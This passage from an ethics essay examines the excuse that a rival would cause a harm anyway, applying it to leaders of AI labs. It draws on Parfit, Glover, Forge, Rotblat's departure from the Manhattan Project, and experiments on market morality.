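A person can cause a harm without making a difference to whether it happens, so he can't show that it wasn't his doing by pointing to someone else who would have caused it. Petersson illustrates this with a variation on the two gunmen. One person does something that will kill a man by the end of the evening. Before it takes effect, a second person shoots the man dead. The second person caused his death, even though the man would have died that evening anyway.

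People are complicit in a wrong when they knowingly contribute to it, and those who object to complicity think this counts against an act even when the contribution doesn't change the outcome. In an example from Butterflies and Wheels, several young men are determined to rob an old man, and the one who does it is not innocent just because his friends were willing to. Petersson argues that even consequentialists could count an act's causal part in a harm against it, though he doesn't insist that they should.

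Glover thinks we often confuse judging an act with judging a person. We might admire Jim if he couldn't bring himself to shoot, and still think he should have shot. Glover suspects that the objection also depends on the doubtful belief that doing harm is much worse than knowingly letting it happen.

Both sides have a point. A leader may be right to go ahead because the alternative is worse, and still be answerable for the harm his company does. A driver who swerves through a fence to avoid a child has done the right thing, but he should still pay for the fence. On this view, the existence of a worse rival could justify a lab in training a model, but it wouldn't reduce what the lab owes to anyone the model harms. Nor would it justify the lab's leader in lobbying against liability.

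### When the rival is uncertain

In the cases so far, the rival was certain to step in. Real leaders have to guess whether he will, and how careful he would be. An example from Parfit suggests how to act on a guess. Ten miners are trapped, and they are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. The water is rising, and a rescuer can close only one of three floodgates.

| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B | Expected number saved |
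|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 saved | 0 saved | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 saved | 10 saved | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 |

The rescuer should close gate 3, even though he knows that closing one of the other gates would save one more life. A leader could be in a similar position. Racing at full speed might be best if his rival is reckless, and stopping might be best if the rival would stop too. Continuing more slowly, with outsiders checking the work, is probably not ideal in either case, but it may be the best choice if he doesn't know which case he is in. People who rely on the excuse can easily overlook such choices, because they consider only doing the thing or leaving it to someone else.

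### An excuse that everyone can use

If the excuse works for one lab, it works for all of them. Each of five leaders can say that the other four would carry on without him. If that excuses each of them, nobody is responsible for a race that none of them would have chosen. Parfit's later view allows this result when everyone's expectations are reasonable, but it is harder to call them reasonable when each leader's predictions about the others depend on what they predict about him.

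Glover describes effects of this kind as spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer people buy it. The belief that everyone else will race can spread in the same way.

Suppose the first of the five leaders races whatever happens. The second races if at least one other does, the third if at least two others do, the fourth if at least three do, and the fifth if all four do. All five will then race, and each of the last four will be correct that enough others are racing. If the second leader stops anyway, the fifth sees only three others racing and stops too. The fourth then sees only two others and stops, and the third sees only one and stops. The second leader's refusal therefore takes three rivals out of the race, even though it looked pointless when all four were racing.

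The refusal would have no effect if the numbers were slightly different, for example if the fifth leader needed only three others to be racing. Glover warns that we rarely know where a spiral begins or how quickly it will move. That uncertainty counts equally against confident claims that restraint is futile and that one brave company would start a trend.

A leader also affects the race by what he says. If he tells the world that nobody can stop it, his rivals learn that he doesn't intend to stop. In his 2015 email, Altman assumed that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, and the company he founded on that belief gave others a reason to hurry.

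### When the original reason has gone

Someone who does a dangerous thing because of a rival should, in principle, stop when the rival does. John Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, explains why weapons designers find this difficult. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented the AK-47 rifle in 1946. Sixty years later he said it upset him to see people use it to kill civilians, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had made it to protect his country. But a designer produces plans, which don't wear out as guns do, so other people can go on using them long after the danger that justified them has passed.

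Forge considers several ways that weapons designers might try to justify their work. They might work only on defensive weapons, but he thinks there are none, because an aggressor also needs to defend himself against the response. They might say that doing calculations in a laboratory harms nobody. Forge replies that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to do harm unless the harm is justified, which he calls the means principle. He doesn't discuss designers who say that somebody else would provide the means, but the principle contains no exception for them.

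He advises designers never to do weapons research in peacetime. If aggression is an immediate threat, he says they should work as a group, keep the patents, license the weapons to the state until the threat is over, and then have any remaining weapons destroyed. He admits that this may be utopian. Such control would be even harder in AI, because a company that sets out to beat one dangerous rival also publishes results and trains employees whom others can hire.

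The atomic bomb shows that a project can continue after the reason for it disappears. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, which removed Leo Szilard's reason for wanting one. In June he and others signed the Franck Report, which proposed demonstrating the weapon on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored the report.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had already left. He had joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944 for the same reason as Szilard. By his own account, he was shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, and he asked to go home. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

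Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in 1944 didn't noticeably delay the bomb. It had almost no influence on his colleagues either, because he agreed not to tell them why he was leaving and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland. But he spent the next sixty years campaigning against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. People listened to him partly because he had left, which is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind.

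Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, and some had respectable reasons, such as a hope that the bomb would end the war with Japan. But they had joined because of Germany, and few seem to have asked themselves in advance what they would do if that reason no longer applied. The heads of AI companies could ask themselves the same question now. Someone who founded a lab so that Google wouldn't be first, or who keeps going because of China, ought to be able to say what he would do if Google or China stopped developing AI.

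### Mice, leprosy and vaccines

Economists have tested whether the excuse changes what people do, though this doesn't settle whether it is a good excuse. Armin Falk and Nora Szech began this line of research in 2013 by offering people money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal experiments, and the experimenters kept alive the ones that participants saved. When people decided alone, 45.9 percent accepted 10 euros. In a market where buyers and sellers bargained over how to split 20 euros, 75.9 percent of the sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. With one buyer and one seller, the figure was 72.2 percent. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

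In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while those in the market had traded for ten rounds. They ran a new experiment that separated the effect of trading in a market from the effect of repeating the choice. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

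| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repeating the decision made people much more willing to give up the donation, while the market made almost no difference. Part of the increase comes from the measure, since anyone who gave in once in ten rounds counts as willing. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, about 57 percent of people in the ten-round groups still counted as willing, whether they decided alone or in the market. The increase came entirely from people who changed their price between rounds. About 40 percent of those who decided alone for ten rounds never did, and they were no more willing to give up the donation than people who decided once.

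This may matter more for AI companies than the original claim about markets does. A leader has to decide with every new model whether to hold back, and giving in once can undo years of restraint.

Neither experiment tells us much about replacement, because when two people bargain, either can save the mouse or the donation by refusing to trade. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested the excuse directly by studying whether people act more selfishly when someone else could step in. Their results are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm against the selfish act limits the excuse's effect. An earlier version with the same title (2017) made the firmer claim that participants didn't use the excuse where such a norm existed, but were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no norm and another person could take their place.

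Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that norms gave much less protection. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade canceled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth more to the traders than the donation, but the profit then shrank until the buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share. The markets differed in how much each person could trade.

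| Limit on each trader | Could one person's refusal reduce the total? | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | Yes | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units | Yes | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit below the whole market | No | 99% | 83% |

In the last market, anyone who refused could expect someone else to make the trade. For the final three trades, buyers and sellers together gained 60 cents and UNICEF lost €4.50.

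To test whether a few selfish people did most of the trading once nothing limited them, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups that contained only people with middling moral views. Those groups still made 99.8 percent of the possible trades. In the original unlimited market, even among the half who had valued the donations more, 72 percent tried to make the least profitable trades.

The traders rated trading as somewhat inappropriate on average, and about equally so in all three markets, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was fine. They traded despite their disapproval when they thought that refusing would be useless.

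Ziegler and colleagues also changed what people believed about others. Before one of the late trades, they showed some participants a past session in which many people had traded, and others a session in which nobody had. Those who saw the inactive session expected about 3.6 other people to trade, compared with 7.3 in the other group, and were 26 percentage points less likely to try to trade themselves. So believing that others will act makes people more likely to act, and the researchers describe how this can become a self-fulfilling cycle. A trader may be right to expect the others to behave selfishly even if they are all decent people, because each of them expects the same of him.

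The two sets of results on norms may be compatible, because the disapproval in the vaccine markets was fairly mild and a stronger norm might have held. Nobody has yet shown how strong the norm would need to be.

### From students to chief executives

The participants in the vaccine experiments were about 21 years old on average, traded anonymously, and earned around €20 for an hour or two. A chief executive decides under his own name, has advisers and months to think, and can gain or lose billions. It is hard to know whether these differences make him more or less likely to refuse. More money is a greater temptation, but a danger to human life is a much stronger reason to refuse than a lost donation of €1.50.

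The harm in the laboratory was also certain, and everybody knew exactly what it was. Leaders of AI companies disagree about how dangerous their models are, and most believe the models will do a great deal of good. A leader who goes ahead may therefore be acting on an honest view of the risks, which none of the traders could claim about a canceled vaccine. But uncertainty also makes it easier for people to believe what suits them.

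The student traders also weren't selected for their role, whereas the people who run frontier labs have come through years of selection that favors those willing to build frontier models. We therefore can't infer from the average student's behavior how often a chief executive would rely on the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

If every lab goes ahead, that doesn't show that the people in charge are indifferent to the danger, or that they would go ahead if they expected the others to stop. In the experiments, groups of students with ordinary scruples made nearly every harmful trade available to them, and learning what others had done changed some of their choices. The students could communicate only by making offers. The heads of the labs can talk to one another in public, so they have less excuse for treating one another's behavior as fixed.
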